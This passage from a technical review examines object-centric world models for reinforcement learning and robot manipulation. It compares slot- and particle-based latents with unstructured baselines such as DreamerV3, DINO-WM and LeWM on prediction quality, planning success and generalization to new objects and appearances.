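The main test compared predictions 20 steps ahead in 500 levels that were not used in training. Averaged over the games, Dyn-O beat DreamerV3 on all four measures of image and video quality. For the distance between real and predicted videos, where lower is better, Dyn-O scored 361 and DreamerV3 scored 693. DreamerV3 also received the Cosmos features, so Dyn-O's advantage doesn't come from a better image encoder alone. In CaveFlyer, however, DreamerV3 was better on three of the four measures.

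These measures compare images, so they are a poor guide to reward. A misplaced background can count for more than a missing enemy, and the measures don't check whether the model predicts the reward correctly. The data also came from an agent that already played well, while an agent that learns inside a world model tries many bad actions at first and may find some that the model wrongly predicts will earn reward. Measuring the effect on reward would require training agents inside both world models, which the study did not do.

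Dyn-O did include a smaller test of reward, which compared a policy trained on slots from its frozen encoder with one trained on the raw Cosmos patches. With three seeds, switching from patches to slots raised reward from 0.90 to 7.67 in Big Fish, from 8.80 to 19.19 in StarPilot and from 8.00 to 8.95 in CoinRun. The StarPilot gain is much larger than the variation between seeds, but the slot policy's reward in Big Fish varied a lot from seed to seed.

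That test did not include DreamerV3, and neither policy learned from imagined rollouts. The slot encoder had trained on a million transitions from each game, whereas the Cosmos encoder had no training specific to Procgen. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on the game's own data rather than from dividing the scene into objects.

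## Why policies fail on object latents: contact, drifting slots and poor separation

Unlike Dyn-O's developers, Ferraro and colleagues trained agents inside both world models they compared. Their object-centric model, DLPWM, reconstructs scenes better than DreamerV3 on most measures and predicts them about as well, yet policies trained on its latents do worse. These policies reach the cube but struggle to grasp and lift it.

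### DLPWM and its particles

DLPWM stores each object as a particle. A slot is a single vector that mixes everything about an object, while a particle has separate entries for:

- position in the image, in pixels
- depth
- scale
- transparency
- visual features, which describe the object's appearance

A person can therefore read the red cube's position from its particle without a decoder. Ferraro and colleagues expected the separation to help the policy too, because a policy that can find an object's position separately from its other attributes should cope better with an unfamiliar combination of shape and colour.

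The particles come from DDLP, an earlier video prediction model. To turn it into a world model, Ferraro and colleagues fed the agent's actions to its dynamics network and added a network that predicts reward. The actor and critic follow DreamerV3. Reaching for a cube requires the positions of both the arm and the cube, so the reward, actor and critic networks each have an aggregator that combines information from the particles. They tried both a graph network and a transformer modelled on SOLD's as the aggregator.

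DLPWM and DreamerV3 trained for 50,000 steps on recorded data. One dataset came from Robosuite's standard cube-lifting task, and the other from a variant with cubes, rings and L-shaped pieces in red, blue or green. Seven of the nine shape-color combinations appeared in training, and the other two were used for testing.

The table uses two measures of image similarity. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and higher is better. LPIPS compares features from a pretrained vision network, and lower is better. The last two columns show scores for predictions over 15 steps.

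| Scenes | SSIM, DreamerV3 | SSIM, DLPWM | LPIPS, DreamerV3 | LPIPS, DLPWM | Predicted LPIPS, DreamerV3 | Predicted LPIPS, DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube lifting | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Mixed objects, familiar | 0.933 | 0.943 | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Mixed objects, new | 0.936 | 0.943 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

DLPWM has the better reconstruction score in five of six comparisons. Its LPIPS leads exceed the reported confidence intervals, but the SSIM gaps do not. The two models are practically equal on predictions.

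The policy then started learning the cube-lifting task online while the world model kept training. The task gives reward in three phases, for reaching, grasping and lifting. With either aggregator, the policy learned to reach the cube in the first 100,000 steps but then had trouble grasping and lifting it. Since the policy got stuck at the same point with both, the choice of aggregator is probably not the main problem.

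Object structure also had little to offer in cube lifting, because there is only one object to find. Ferraro and colleagues report no policy results for the mixed objects, so their original idea about new combinations remains untested for control.

### The cube's latent changes before contact

To find out what goes wrong when the arm nears the cube, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 contacts between the two over 10 test episodes. They aligned the frames so that contact happened at frame 0 and tracked the latent entries for the cube's position, scale and visual features. These entries should stay constant until the arm touches the cube, but all three started changing up to ten frames earlier, as the arm approached.

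This is a representation shift, an unwanted change in an object's latent when the object has not changed. Suppose the red cube's particle drifts by a few pixels as the gripper approaches. The policy can tolerate that error while the gripper is still crossing the table, but the gripper may miss if it is about to close around the cube. The shift would therefore do the most damage when DLPWM's policies fail.

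The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Ferraro and colleagues used two seeds per agent and observed the shift without manipulating it. In their abstract, they call the shift a key driver of unstable policy learning, but in their discussion they present this as a hypothesis, which fits the data better.

Some of the change may also be legitimate, because a nearby gripper hides part of the cube and casts a shadow on it, which should alter the visual features a little. Neither effect should alter the position entry. DreamerV3 represents the arm and the cube in one latent, so its state must also change as the arm approaches, yet it still does better. A change in the latent is therefore not enough to ruin a policy. The harm depends on whether the change gives the policy wrong information about the cube, which the analysis does not measure.

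Other causes could produce the same failure. For example, a reward predictor trained on few successful grasps could guide the policy poorly after it reaches the cube. The object-centric ObjectZero also slightly beat DreamerV3 on Robosuite's Block Lifting task, which suggests that object latents can support grasping.

A better test would be to intervene, either by holding the cube's particle fixed while the arm approaches and releasing it at contact, or by replacing the particle's position entry with the cube's true position from the simulator. If the policy then learned to grasp, the shift would be the likely cause of the earlier failure.

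Ferraro and colleagues instead propose a remedy, which they have not tested. The policy would receive a moving average of each object's latent along with the current value:

$$\bar z_t=\beta\,\bar z_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,z_t$$

This works well against brief errors. With $\beta=0.8$, a 5-pixel error that lasts one frame moves the average by only 1 pixel. But if the error lasts ten frames, as the contact analysis suggests it can, the average moves by about 4.5 pixels. A slower average with $\beta=0.98$ would move by less than 1 pixel, but it would respond just as slowly when the cube really moved. The policy would also get the current value, which responds immediately but contains the error. The remedy might help with flicker but looks less promising for drift that builds up over the whole approach.

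Newer object-centric models still face problems around contact. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026) trains the encoder, decoder and dynamics of a later particle model together, and gives each particle its own latent action to account for events such as a gripper's random movements. This might help separate the cube's changes from the gripper's, but confirming it would require a measurement around contact like the one for DLPWM. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports better planning on several robot-arm tasks, but lists as a limitation that one slot may merge several objects or an object may be split, which can make it hard to reason about contact points.

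### When slots trade places

Slots can also mislead the policy when no contact is involved. Video encoders such as SAVi carry slots over from frame to frame but don't guarantee that each slot stays on its object.

When two slots trade places, the dynamics model receives data in which two cubes seem to jump across the table in one step. A planner that compares slots by number also gets the wrong distance to its goal. Suppose the predicted red cube is at position 2 and the blue cube at 8, while the goal has red at 3 and blue at 8. The prediction is nearly right. But if the goal's slots come out in the opposite order, the planner compares red with blue and gets a mean squared distance of

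$$\frac{(2-8)^2+(8-3)^2}{2}=30.5$$

instead of 0.5.

The usual repair is to look for the pairing $\pi$ of predicted slots $\hat z_k$ and goal slots that gives the smallest distance:

$$J=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat z_k-z_{\pi(k),\text{goal}}\rVert^2$$

Two sets of four slots can be paired in 24 ways, and two sets of ten in more than 3.6 million, so planners use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) and *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) both match slots this way during planning.

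Matching can itself introduce an error. Suppose the goal is to swap the red and blue cubes, and the slots encode position much more strongly than colour. The difference in position might add 25 to the squared distance between two slots, and the difference in colour only 1. The algorithm then pairs the red cube with the blue cube that the goal shows in the same place, because their squared distance is only 1. The planner therefore measures a small distance to the goal before anything has moved, as if the task were almost finished. How often this happens depends on how much of each slot describes colour.

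*DynaSlots* (2026), which pretrains slots for robot manipulation, suggests how much performance depends on keeping slots consistent over time. The full system scores 80.8 percent on Meta-World tasks and 88.0 percent on tasks from Adroit, another manipulation benchmark. Removing the link between frames, so that Slot Attention started afresh on each image, lowered these scores by 12.3 and 12.0 points. Removing any one of the other training objectives lowered them by no more than 3 points. But the link may also carry useful information from earlier frames, so inconsistent slots may not explain the whole drop.

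SlotContrast, the encoder that let Nazirjonov and colleagues plan without matching, uses an extra loss to keep slots from drifting. The loss compares slots across consecutive frames and is lower when each slot resembles its own earlier version and differs from the others.

### An encoder that has never seen a lifted block

Freezing a slot encoder after training it on random play causes another problem, because the agent's camera images look less like the encoder's training images as the agent improves. A robot arm that moves at random hardly ever lifts a block, while a good policy does so constantly.

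To illustrate the problem, Mosbach and colleagues compared a frozen SAVi encoder with one that kept training alongside the agent on SOLD's Pick tasks. In one episode, the frozen encoder's reconstruction of a green cube dissolved as the gripper lifted it. In another, when the gripper lifted a blue block, the frozen encoder merged it with blue parts of the robot and reconstructed a piece of the arm between the gripper's fingers, where the block should have been. The fine-tuned encoder reconstructed both episodes accurately.

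Judging by the reconstructions, the frozen encoder almost certainly loses the block, and a policy can't reliably place a block that is missing from its latent. But Mosbach and colleagues give no success rates for an agent with the frozen encoder, so the effect on performance is unknown. The closest evidence from reward is ROCA's recoloring test, where the agent learned only if its encoder kept training.

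Freezing the encoder isn't always harmful. ObjectZero also had a frozen encoder and still nearly matched EfficientZeroV2 on Block Lifting. It used DINOSAUR, which builds on DINO features pretrained on a much wider range of images than random play on one table provides. That variety may have helped with lifted cubes.

Researchers can also choose better pretraining data. For a pushing task, Nam and colleagues trained their encoder on a version of the scenes in which every object moved at random, so it saw objects in many positions that a random agent would rarely produce. This is easy in a simulator but much harder with a real robot, where somebody has to move the objects.

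### C-JEPA: the same features with and without slots

These failures may come from bad slots, in which case better encoders would remove them. Testing this requires changing the slots while keeping the rest of the agent fixed. The most direct test builds on C-JEPA, the world model of Nam and colleagues.

C-JEPA predicts future slots without reconstructing images. Its encoder, VideoSAUR, turns frozen DINOv2 features into slots, and a transformer predicts the next set from the last three frames it sees. During training, the method also hides some objects from the transformer. It removes a hidden object's slot from the recent history except for the earliest frame, which tells the transformer which object to fill in. The training loss is

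$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{history}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{future}}$$

where the first term penalizes errors in the hidden past slots and the second penalizes errors in the future ones. The purpose is to stop the model from simply continuing each object's own motion. If the red cube's slot is missing and the cube has moved, the model has to work out its position from things like the path of the arm.

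C-JEPA also takes in proprioception, the robot's own readings of its position and movement. These four numbers enter the transformer as one token, and the action enters as another.

Nam and colleagues tested the model on PushT, a two-dimensional task where a round agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. A trial succeeds if the position error is below 20 pixels and the angle error is within 20 degrees. The main baseline is DINO-WM, an unstructured world model that predicts a grid of 196 DINOv2 patch features. All the models in the table start from DINOv2 features and plan by sampling action sequences.

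| World model | Latent | Success | Cost against DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 patches | 91.3% | |
| DINO-WM's predictor with slots | 4 slots | 60.7% | +30.7 points |
| C-JEPA without hidden objects | 4 slots | 76.0% | +15.3 points |
| C-JEPA, one hidden object | 4 slots | 88.7% | +2.7 points |

In one of the clearest comparisons in the literature, Nam and colleagues put slots into DINO-WM and kept its predictor, and success fell by almost 31 points. A different predictor recovered half of the loss, and hiding objects during training recovered most of the rest. The remaining gap of 2.7 points is small enough to be noise. The same slots can therefore cause a large loss in success or almost none, depending on the network that predicts them, much as the results with SLATE's slots depended on the aggregator. C-JEPA also plans much faster than DINO-WM because it predicts far fewer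 vectors.

How information is hidden also matters. Hiding two of the four objects lowered C-JEPA's success rate to 82.7 percent. When Nam and colleagues instead hid connected blocks of slots and time steps, the rate fell to 55.3 percent at the lower masking level and 5.3 percent at the higher one.

### Better slots with the planner held fixed

Nazirjonov and colleagues noticed that on PushT, VideoSAUR, which produces C-JEPA's slots, split objects between slots and mixed them with the background. C-JEPA still planned well. If dividing a scene into objects is what helps planning, these slots should have led to bad plans.

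One experiment varied slot quality by saving copies of a SlotContrast encoder at different stages of training, from early ones with messy slots to late ones with clean slots. A separate world model was trained on each copy, using C-JEPA's predictor without hidden objects or proprioception, and the planner stayed the same.

PushT success rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO. Success levelled off at high slot quality, where the quality scores had also stopped rising.

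The result is good evidence that poor slots hurt planning, but the correlation doesn't show why. The copies come from one encoder at different stages of training. A later copy separates objects more cleanly, but it may also record their positions more precisely and keep their slots more consistent. Any of these could improve the plans. An experiment that blurred the masks while preserving the position information, or the reverse, could distinguish these explanations.

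The study then crossed the two encoders with C-JEPA's two aids. The table shows PushT success rates over three seeds, with standard deviations between 2 and 7 points.

| Encoder | Proprioception | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast (good slots) | yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast (good slots) | no | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR (poor slots) | yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
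| VideoSAUR (poor slots) | no | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Good slots alone reach 84.7 percent, and poor slots alone reach 74.7 percent. With proprioception and one hidden slot, poor slots reach 85.3 percent, but neither aid improves the results for good slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the aids only compensate for poor slots.

With the poor slots, adding proprioception alone changes almost nothing, and hiding a slot without proprioception lowers performance by 23 points. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut, filling in the hidden slot from the robot's own readings rather than from the way objects affect each other. That would explain why the combination works, although the table alone doesn't prove it.

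Without proprioception, hiding two slots hurts performance more with the good encoder than with the poor one, possibly because the poor encoder's slots overlap. If part of the T-shaped block also appears in the agent's slot, hiding the block's slot leaves that part visible. When each object has exactly one slot, hiding two of the four slots removes half the scene.

Hiding objects during training can help in other settings. Nam and colleagues also tested C-JEPA on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Training with hidden objects raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7 to 68.8 percent. The videos have no robot and no proprioception, so the suspected shortcut can't explain the gain. But answering questions about collisions is a different skill from controlling a robot.

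Cleaner slots, better features and stable slot identities may each have contributed to the 10-point difference between good and poor slots. SlotContrast used newer DINOv3 features, while C-JEPA's VideoSAUR was built on DINOv2. SlotContrast also keeps each slot on the same object, so its planner didn't need the Hungarian algorithm.

Slot quality can also depend on the number of slots. *DynaSlots* scored best with six. With four, it had too few to separate the scene and scored 6.3 points lower on Meta-World and 5.5 lower on Adroit than with six. With eight, it split objects into fragments and scored 3.3 and 3.5 points lower. A researcher who picks the wrong number may blame object structure for a loss that adding or removing a few slots would fix.

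### A weak test on OGBench-Cube

In the study's second environment, OGBench-Cube, a simulated robot arm must bring a cube to within 4 centimetres of a goal position. It is a much weaker test of slot quality, because a random policy succeeds 48 percent of the time. Success does not depend on where the arm ends up, and in many trials the cube may need to move very little.

The world model with good slots reached 72.7 percent, which sounds close to its PushT score. But random play succeeds on only 2 percent of PushT trials. Measured as a share of the possible improvement over random play, the two results are

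$$\frac{84.7-2}{100-2}=84\%\qquad\frac{72.7-48}{100-48}=48\%$$

so the planner achieved much less on the cube task than the raw score suggests.

The sweep also levelled off early on OGBench-Cube. FG-ARI and mBO were high from the start because the large arm is easy to separate from the background and dominates both scores. The small cube contributes little to either, so an encoder could blur it badly and still score well, even though the trial's success depends on the cube. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore call for quality measures that take the task into account.

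On PushT, the performance lost by using good slots instead of an unstructured latent is probably small and could be zero. The sweep has no unstructured agent, but Nam and colleagues measured DINO-WM at 91.3 percent with the same success criterion and the same number of sampled plans. The good slots reached 84.7 percent, which is 6.6 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two groups' results for the full C-JEPA recipe differ by about 3 points, and because DINO-WM had proprioception while the good slots did not.

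### Slot-MPC: planning with demonstrations

PushT is a 2D task with one block to move. Slot-MPC (Spieler et al.) plans with slots on four simulated 3D tasks. In Button Press and Lever Pull, both from Meta-World, the robot has to operate a mechanism. In Stack, it places one block on another, and in Square, it fits a square nut over a peg.

The agent trains without rewards and works as follows:

1. A SAVi encoder learns four slots from 9,000 sequences of random play.
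2. A transformer learns from the same data to predict how actions change the slots.
3. A policy learns to imitate expert demonstrations, 200 for each Meta-World task and 1,800 for each of the others.
4. At test time, the agent receives an image of the finished task. The policy proposes a sequence of actions, and the agent adjusts it in three small steps to bring the predicted slots closer to those of the goal image.
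5. The agent carries out the first action and plans again.

Most planners in this area sample many random action sequences. Slot-MPC instead uses the gradient of the distance to the goal to adjust each action. The table compares Slot-MPC with several baselines and with versions that lack one of its parts. Each number is the percentage of 50 test episodes that succeeded.

| Agent | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
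|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| One latent vector instead of slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Imitation policy without planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| Planning without the imitation policy | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled plans instead of gradients | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 64 | 56 | 30 | 0 |
| Goal-conditioned imitation (GC-BC) | 54 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

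Slot-MPC matches DreamerV3 within the margin of error on the two Meta-World tasks. Its 12-point lead on Stack could also be chance, since the 95 percent intervals overlap (29 to 56 percent for Slot-MPC, 19 to 44 percent for DreamerV3). The difference on Square, 22 percent against zero, is clear.

Slot-MPC and DreamerV3 learned from different information, so comparing them doesn't measure the cost of object structure. Slot-MPC had demonstrations and an image of the goal. DreamerV3 had neither, but it received rewards and trained online for 1 million steps on each Meta-World task and 5 million on each of the others. Random actions almost never complete a task like Square, which strongly favours an agent that has learned from expert demonstrations.

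Replacing the slots with a single latent vector is a better test, because the data and the planner stay the same. Slots made almost no difference on the Meta-World tasks, but they added 22 points on Stack and 18 on Square. Both gains are more than twice their standard error, though that error includes only the randomness of the test episodes, not the variation between training runs. The single vector comes from the same kind of convolutional autoencoder that made SOLD's ablation such a weak baseline. The autoencoder seems to hurt performance less here, since the single-vector version comes close to DreamerV3 on both Meta-World tasks.

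Most of this gain seems to come from imitation rather than planning. Without planning, Slot-MPC's imitation policy reaches 36 percent on Stack and 18 percent on Square, well above what the single-vector version reaches with planning. Planning adds only 6 points on Stack and 4 on Square. The slots apparently give the policy a better input for copying an expert, but these results give little evidence on whether slots make a world model better for planning.

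DINO-WM's zero success rates are even weaker evidence about latents, because it plans by sampling and has no imitation policy to start from. When Spieler and colleagues used a sampling planner with their own slots, success fell to 4 percent or less, even with the imitation policy. DINO-WM was designed for short trials with the goal 25 steps away. In those trials it succeeded at Button Press 56 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Slot-MPC. With the goal 50 steps away, its success rate dropped to 28 percent.

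Slot-MPC's remaining failures on the Meta-World tasks again happen at contact. The arm often gets very close to the goal but then fails to press the button all the way or slips off the lever. The goal image may explain this, because a button that is almost pressed looks nearly the same as one that is fully pressed. The distance between the slots is then already tiny, and pushing harder would barely reduce it. SOLD, which learned from rewards, pressed a Meta-World button successfully every time, so the near misses may come mainly from planning toward an image rather than from object latents.

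Spieler and colleagues also measured the distance to the goal with slot masks instead of slot vectors. Success fell from 42 to 30 percent on Stack and from 22 to 10 percent on Square, because the masks gave too much weight to the background and large objects. FG-ARI and mBO similarly give small objects too little weight when they are used to score the slots on OGBench-Cube.

### Failures that better encoders may not fix

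Better encoders already handle drifting slots and poor separation fairly well. SlotContrast keeps slots on the same objects without a matching step, and cleaner slots raise PushT success until other sources of error dominate. About 15 percent of PushT trials still fail with the best slots, and improving the masks further seems unlikely to prevent many of these failures.

The effect of contact is harder to judge. On OGBench-Cube, SlotContrast's masks separate the gripper from the cube even while the gripper is holding it, so touching objects can be separated. But a mask shows only which pixels belong to a slot. The slot's 128 numbers could still drift as the gripper approaches, as DLPWM's particles did, even if the masks still separate the two objects.

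SOLD did worse than DreamerV3 on fixed-target Push, and this result is the hardest to blame on bad slots. SOLD's encoder kept training with the agent, its masks were sharp and the blocks stayed on the table. A shift near contact might still have hurt SOLD, or the cause might be its dynamics model or policy. Mosbach and colleagues didn't vary slot quality in that task, so their results can't separate these explanations.

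The slot-quality sweep can't fill this gap, because its agent has no learned policy. Its planner searches for actions at test time by measuring distances between slots, so it is directly sensitive to their layout. A policy network trained on thousands of imagined rollouts might learn to tolerate errors in the slots or to exploit them. To find out, one could train SOLD's actor and critic on SlotContrast encoders of varying quality and compare them with DreamerV3 on the same pushing and lifting tasks. The experiment should also record how each object's slot changes in the frames before contact.

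## Generalization to new objects, numbers and appearances

Almost all the scores so far come from scenes like the ones the agent trained on. The second promise of object-centric latents is that they help agents generalize to different scenes. Researchers test this by training an agent under one set of conditions and measuring its reward or success under another.

A shift can move the cost of object structure in either direction. If $D_U$ and $D_O$ are the amounts by which the unstructured and the object-centric agent's scores fall, the cost after the shift is

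$$C_{\text{shift}}=C+(D_O-D_U)$$

Suppose new cubes on the table lower the unstructured agent's success rate from 85 to 55 percent and the object-centric agent's from 80 to 70 percent. The object-centric agent then goes from 5 points behind to 15 points ahead. But a higher score after a shift doesn't prove better generalization, because an agent that was already ahead can lose as many points as the other and still score higher.

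### Four kinds of shift

Slots should help the agent handle extra cubes, because the dynamics model processes every slot in the same way. But the encoder needs enough slots for all the objects, and an aggregator that sums the slots will produce larger totals than the policy received in training.

If one distractor changes colour or texture, only its slot should change, whereas a single vector representing the whole scene may change throughout. Slots offer less protection against a new background or new lighting, which can alter every slot. They also can't help a policy that looks for a red target if the target changes colour.

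An object's shape affects both how it looks and how it moves when touched. For example, the same push turns an L-shaped block differently from a T-shaped one. Dividing the scene into objects doesn't give the model information about how a new shape will move, so slots should help little unless the model has trained on many shapes.

A new combination reuses known properties, as when an agent trained on green cubes and red rings encounters a green ring. Slots should generalize better to new groups of familiar objects than to a new mix of properties within one object, because a slot may not represent colour separately from shape.

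### More objects than in training

In an early test of generalization to more objects, Yoon and colleagues (2023) took PPO agents trained on scenes with four objects and ran them on scenes with up to six. The table gives success rates with four objects and then with six.

| Task | True state | CNN | SLATE | Large Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | 95.3 → 88.7% | 95.7 → 91.0% | 93.7 → 90.7% | 96.7 → 90.7% |
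| Object Comparison | 93.3 → 87.0% | 20.7 → 20.3% | 95.0 → 92.3% | 93.0 → 85.3% |
| Property Comparison | 94.3 → 90.3% | 26.3 → 17.7% | 92.7 → 91.3% | 95.7 → 89.7% |

Slot agents still perform well, but on Object Goal the CNN does too, as expected, since two more distractors don't change what the agent has to find. Results on Object Interaction were similar with one extra distractor. On the comparison tasks, the CNN had never learned to find the target, so it had nothing to generalize. The test therefore shows that slot agents can compare more objects than they trained on, but not that a competent unstructured agent would fail.

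The CNN's 91.0 percent with six objects is much better than the 74.6 percent it reached when trained on six from the start. Crowded scenes seem to have slowed its learning rather than exceeded what it could represent, so training on simpler scenes first might remove much of the advantage slots had with six objects.

Newer evidence favours slots more clearly. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FIOC-WM, a world model built on slots from frozen DINOv2 or R3M features. It divides each object's latent into a constant part $c$, for properties such as colour and mass, and a changing part $d$, for position and velocity. Leaving out random noise, the prediction for object $i$ is

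$$d^i_{t+1}=f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t,c^i,a_t)+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_t(i)}f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t,d^j_t,c^j)$$

where $a_t$ is the action and $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ is the set of objects that interact with object $i$ at that moment. An extra cube only adds terms of a familiar kind, and adds none while it sits untouched. A high-level policy chooses which objects should interact next, and a low-level policy carries out the interaction.

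Feng and colleagues trained agents on a simulated Fetch robot arm with three objects and tested them with six and eight, keeping FIOC-WM's world model fixed. One baseline was EIT, a model-free object-centric agent that Haramati, Daniel and Tamar introduced in their 2024 work on entity-centric reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Three objects (training) | Six objects | Eight objects |
|---|---|---|---|
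| DreamerV3 | 96% | 54% | 44% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 62% | 53% |
| EIT | 94% | 77% | 62% |
| FIOC-WM | 93% | 81% | 70% |

FIOC-WM scores 4 points lower than TD-MPC2 with three objects, but 19 points higher with six and 17 higher with eight. Feng and colleagues give no error bars for this test, but the gaps are large. FIOC-WM differs from the unstructured agents in much more than its latent, so the latent alone may not explain its advantage. However, EIT, which has no world model, also keeps more of its score than either unstructured agent, so the object structure that EIT and FIOC-WM share is a likely cause.

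DreamerV3's drop looks much larger than the CNN's small drop on Object Goal. The added objects in Object Goal are distractors, while in the Fetch tasks the arm must push or switch several objects, so more objects probably also mean a longer task. But length alone doesn't account for the drop. If each object carried the same independent risk of failure, an agent that succeeds 96 percent of the time with three objects would succeed about 92 percent of the time with six.

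### New colours and the comparison tasks

Yoon and colleagues also tested colours that the agents had never seen. On Object Goal and Object Interaction they recoloured only the distractors, and most agents' scores barely changed. With three new colours on Object Goal, the CNN succeeded 96.0 percent of the time and SLATE 89.3 percent. The VAE, which was already weak, fell from 62.3 to 39.7 percent.

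On the comparison tasks any object could have a new colour, and the results were much worse.

| Agent | Object Comparison: no new colours | One | Two | Property Comparison: no new colours | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 93.3% | 48.0% | 18.3% | 94.3% | 66.3% | 29.3% |
| SLATE | 95.0% | 63.7% | 64.7% | 92.7% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Slot Attention | 93.7% | 60.0% | 37.7% | 92.0% | 51.3% | 35.7% |
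| Large Slot Attention | 93.0% | 92.3% | 65.0% | 95.7% | 45.3% | 44.3% |

With two new colours, every agent that had learned the tasks lost at least 28 points, and the agent given the true state fell to about chance. Large Slot Attention was the one exception to the pattern, keeping its score on Object Comparison when only one colour was new.

The colour encoding helps explain the true-state result. That agent receives each colour as an arbitrary index number, and a policy trained on two index numbers has no basis for interpreting a third. A slot for a pink square is probably closer to the slots in the policy's training data. If the true state had given colours as amounts of red, green and blue, the agent might have generalized better.

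The failure could lie in the encoder, which may represent a pink square badly, or in the policy. Two further experiments with SLATE suggest that the policy is at fault. In the first, a policy trained on colours and shapes that were missing from the encoder's pretraining images reached 96.3 percent success on Object Comparison and 90.0 percent on Property Comparison. The encoder could therefore represent unfamiliar objects well enough for the policy to learn both tasks. In the second, the test colours were included in the encoder's pretraining images but not in the policy's training. Success on Property Comparison was 56.7 percent, no better than the 59.0 percent when the colours were new to both.

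A familiar encoder did seem to help with shapes, with 66.3 percent compared to 52.7, although the second figure varied a lot between runs. The result also differed in ROCA's recolouring test, where the agent recovered when its encoder kept training.

The comparison agents trained with only two colours and two shapes. An agent can solve such a task by learning which of a few patterns marks the target, without learning a general rule for "different". Training the policy on ten colours might improve its generalization more than a better encoder would.

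New shapes lowered the comparison scores by similar amounts. With two new shapes, SLATE's score fell from 95.0 to 44.7 percent on Object Comparison. But the agent only has to touch the target in these tasks, so a star behaves like a square and new shapes change only the objects' appearance.

### Slots, patches and a single vector on PushT

Nazirjonov and colleagues compared their slot model with two unstructured world models on PushT, where shape affects the physics. The first, DINO-WM, is the patch-based model from the C-JEPA comparison. The second, LeWM, compresses each image into one vector, using a vision transformer trained from scratch together with the world model. All three plan with the same search and number of sampled action sequences.

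Each model trained on a single version of the scene, with a blue round agent, a grey T-shaped block and a white background. At test time the researchers changed one factor at a time:

- the colour of the agent, block, goal or background, or an added distractor
- the size of the agent or block, by half in either direction
- the shape of the agent (an L, square or plus) or of the block (an L, square or I)

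When objects changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rates, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three models, especially LeWM, which summarizes the whole image in a single vector. Every model failed on new shapes, and Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to the changed contact physics.

The failure on new shapes is expected, because the training data contained only one block shape. A model trained only on a T-shaped block cannot learn how an L-shaped block turns, whatever form its latent takes. Slots might still help a model trained on many shapes, but this experiment can't test that.

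On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM both stayed close to their normal success rates under every shift, including cubes 40 percent larger or smaller. LeWM performed fairly well when the cube or arm changed, but a different floor colour or a camera turned by 5 degrees brought its success rate close to the 48 percent of random play. The results of the slot model and DINO-WM, which both use pretrained features, differ even less here than on PushT.

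The slot model's lead over DINO-WM is also uncertain. Each success rate comes from three seeds with 50 goals each, so when two models succeed about 85 percent of the time, a gap of less than about 8 points between them could be due to chance.

### Object structure or pretrained features

Unlike LeWM, the two robust models use an encoder pretrained on a huge range of images. DINO features are learned from photographs of objects in many colours, so they have to describe a red block and a grey block in related ways. LeWM's encoder was trained only on PushT, where the block was always grey. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore conclude that the pretrained features appear to be the main source of robustness to new appearances.

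Laying out the possible combinations shows how much is still missing.

| Latent | Frozen pretrained features | Encoder trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | Slot model | Not tested |
| Grid of patches | DINO-WM | Not tested |
| Single vector | Not tested | LeWM |

LeWM differs from the slot model in both its latent and its pretraining. DINO-WM is a fairer comparison, but its patches came from DINOv2 and the slots from the newer DINOv3, so even a real lead for the slot model might come from the newer features.

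An experiment could separate the two explanations by testing the untested combinations of features and layout with one version of DINO, the same training data and the same planner. If slots trained from scratch collapsed as LeWM did, pretraining would explain most of the robustness. If they held up while a patch grid trained from scratch failed, the robustness would be due to object structure. Testing a single vector made by pooling DINO features would show whether layout matters once the features are good.

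### Robot policies with the same vision network

The closest existing test comes from robot imitation learning, where a policy copies expert demonstrations and receives no reward. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy that receives 196 patch features from a frozen DINOv2 network with one that receives ten slots, which a Slot Attention layer extracts from the same network. Both policies use the same transformer architecture, and the vision networks stay frozen while the policies train.

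The policies were tested on simulated Meta-World tasks and on four tasks with a real Franka arm, such as stacking bowls in a pan and putting cans in a bin. The table gives success rates after each shift and includes two other patch encoders: Theia, which combines what several vision networks have learned, and ResNet-50, an older convolutional network.

| Input to the policy | Simulation: distractors | Simulation: textures | Simulation: lighting | Real arm: distractors | Real arm: textures |
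|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia patches | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 patches | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| DINOv2 slots | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| DINOv2 slots, trained on robot video | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

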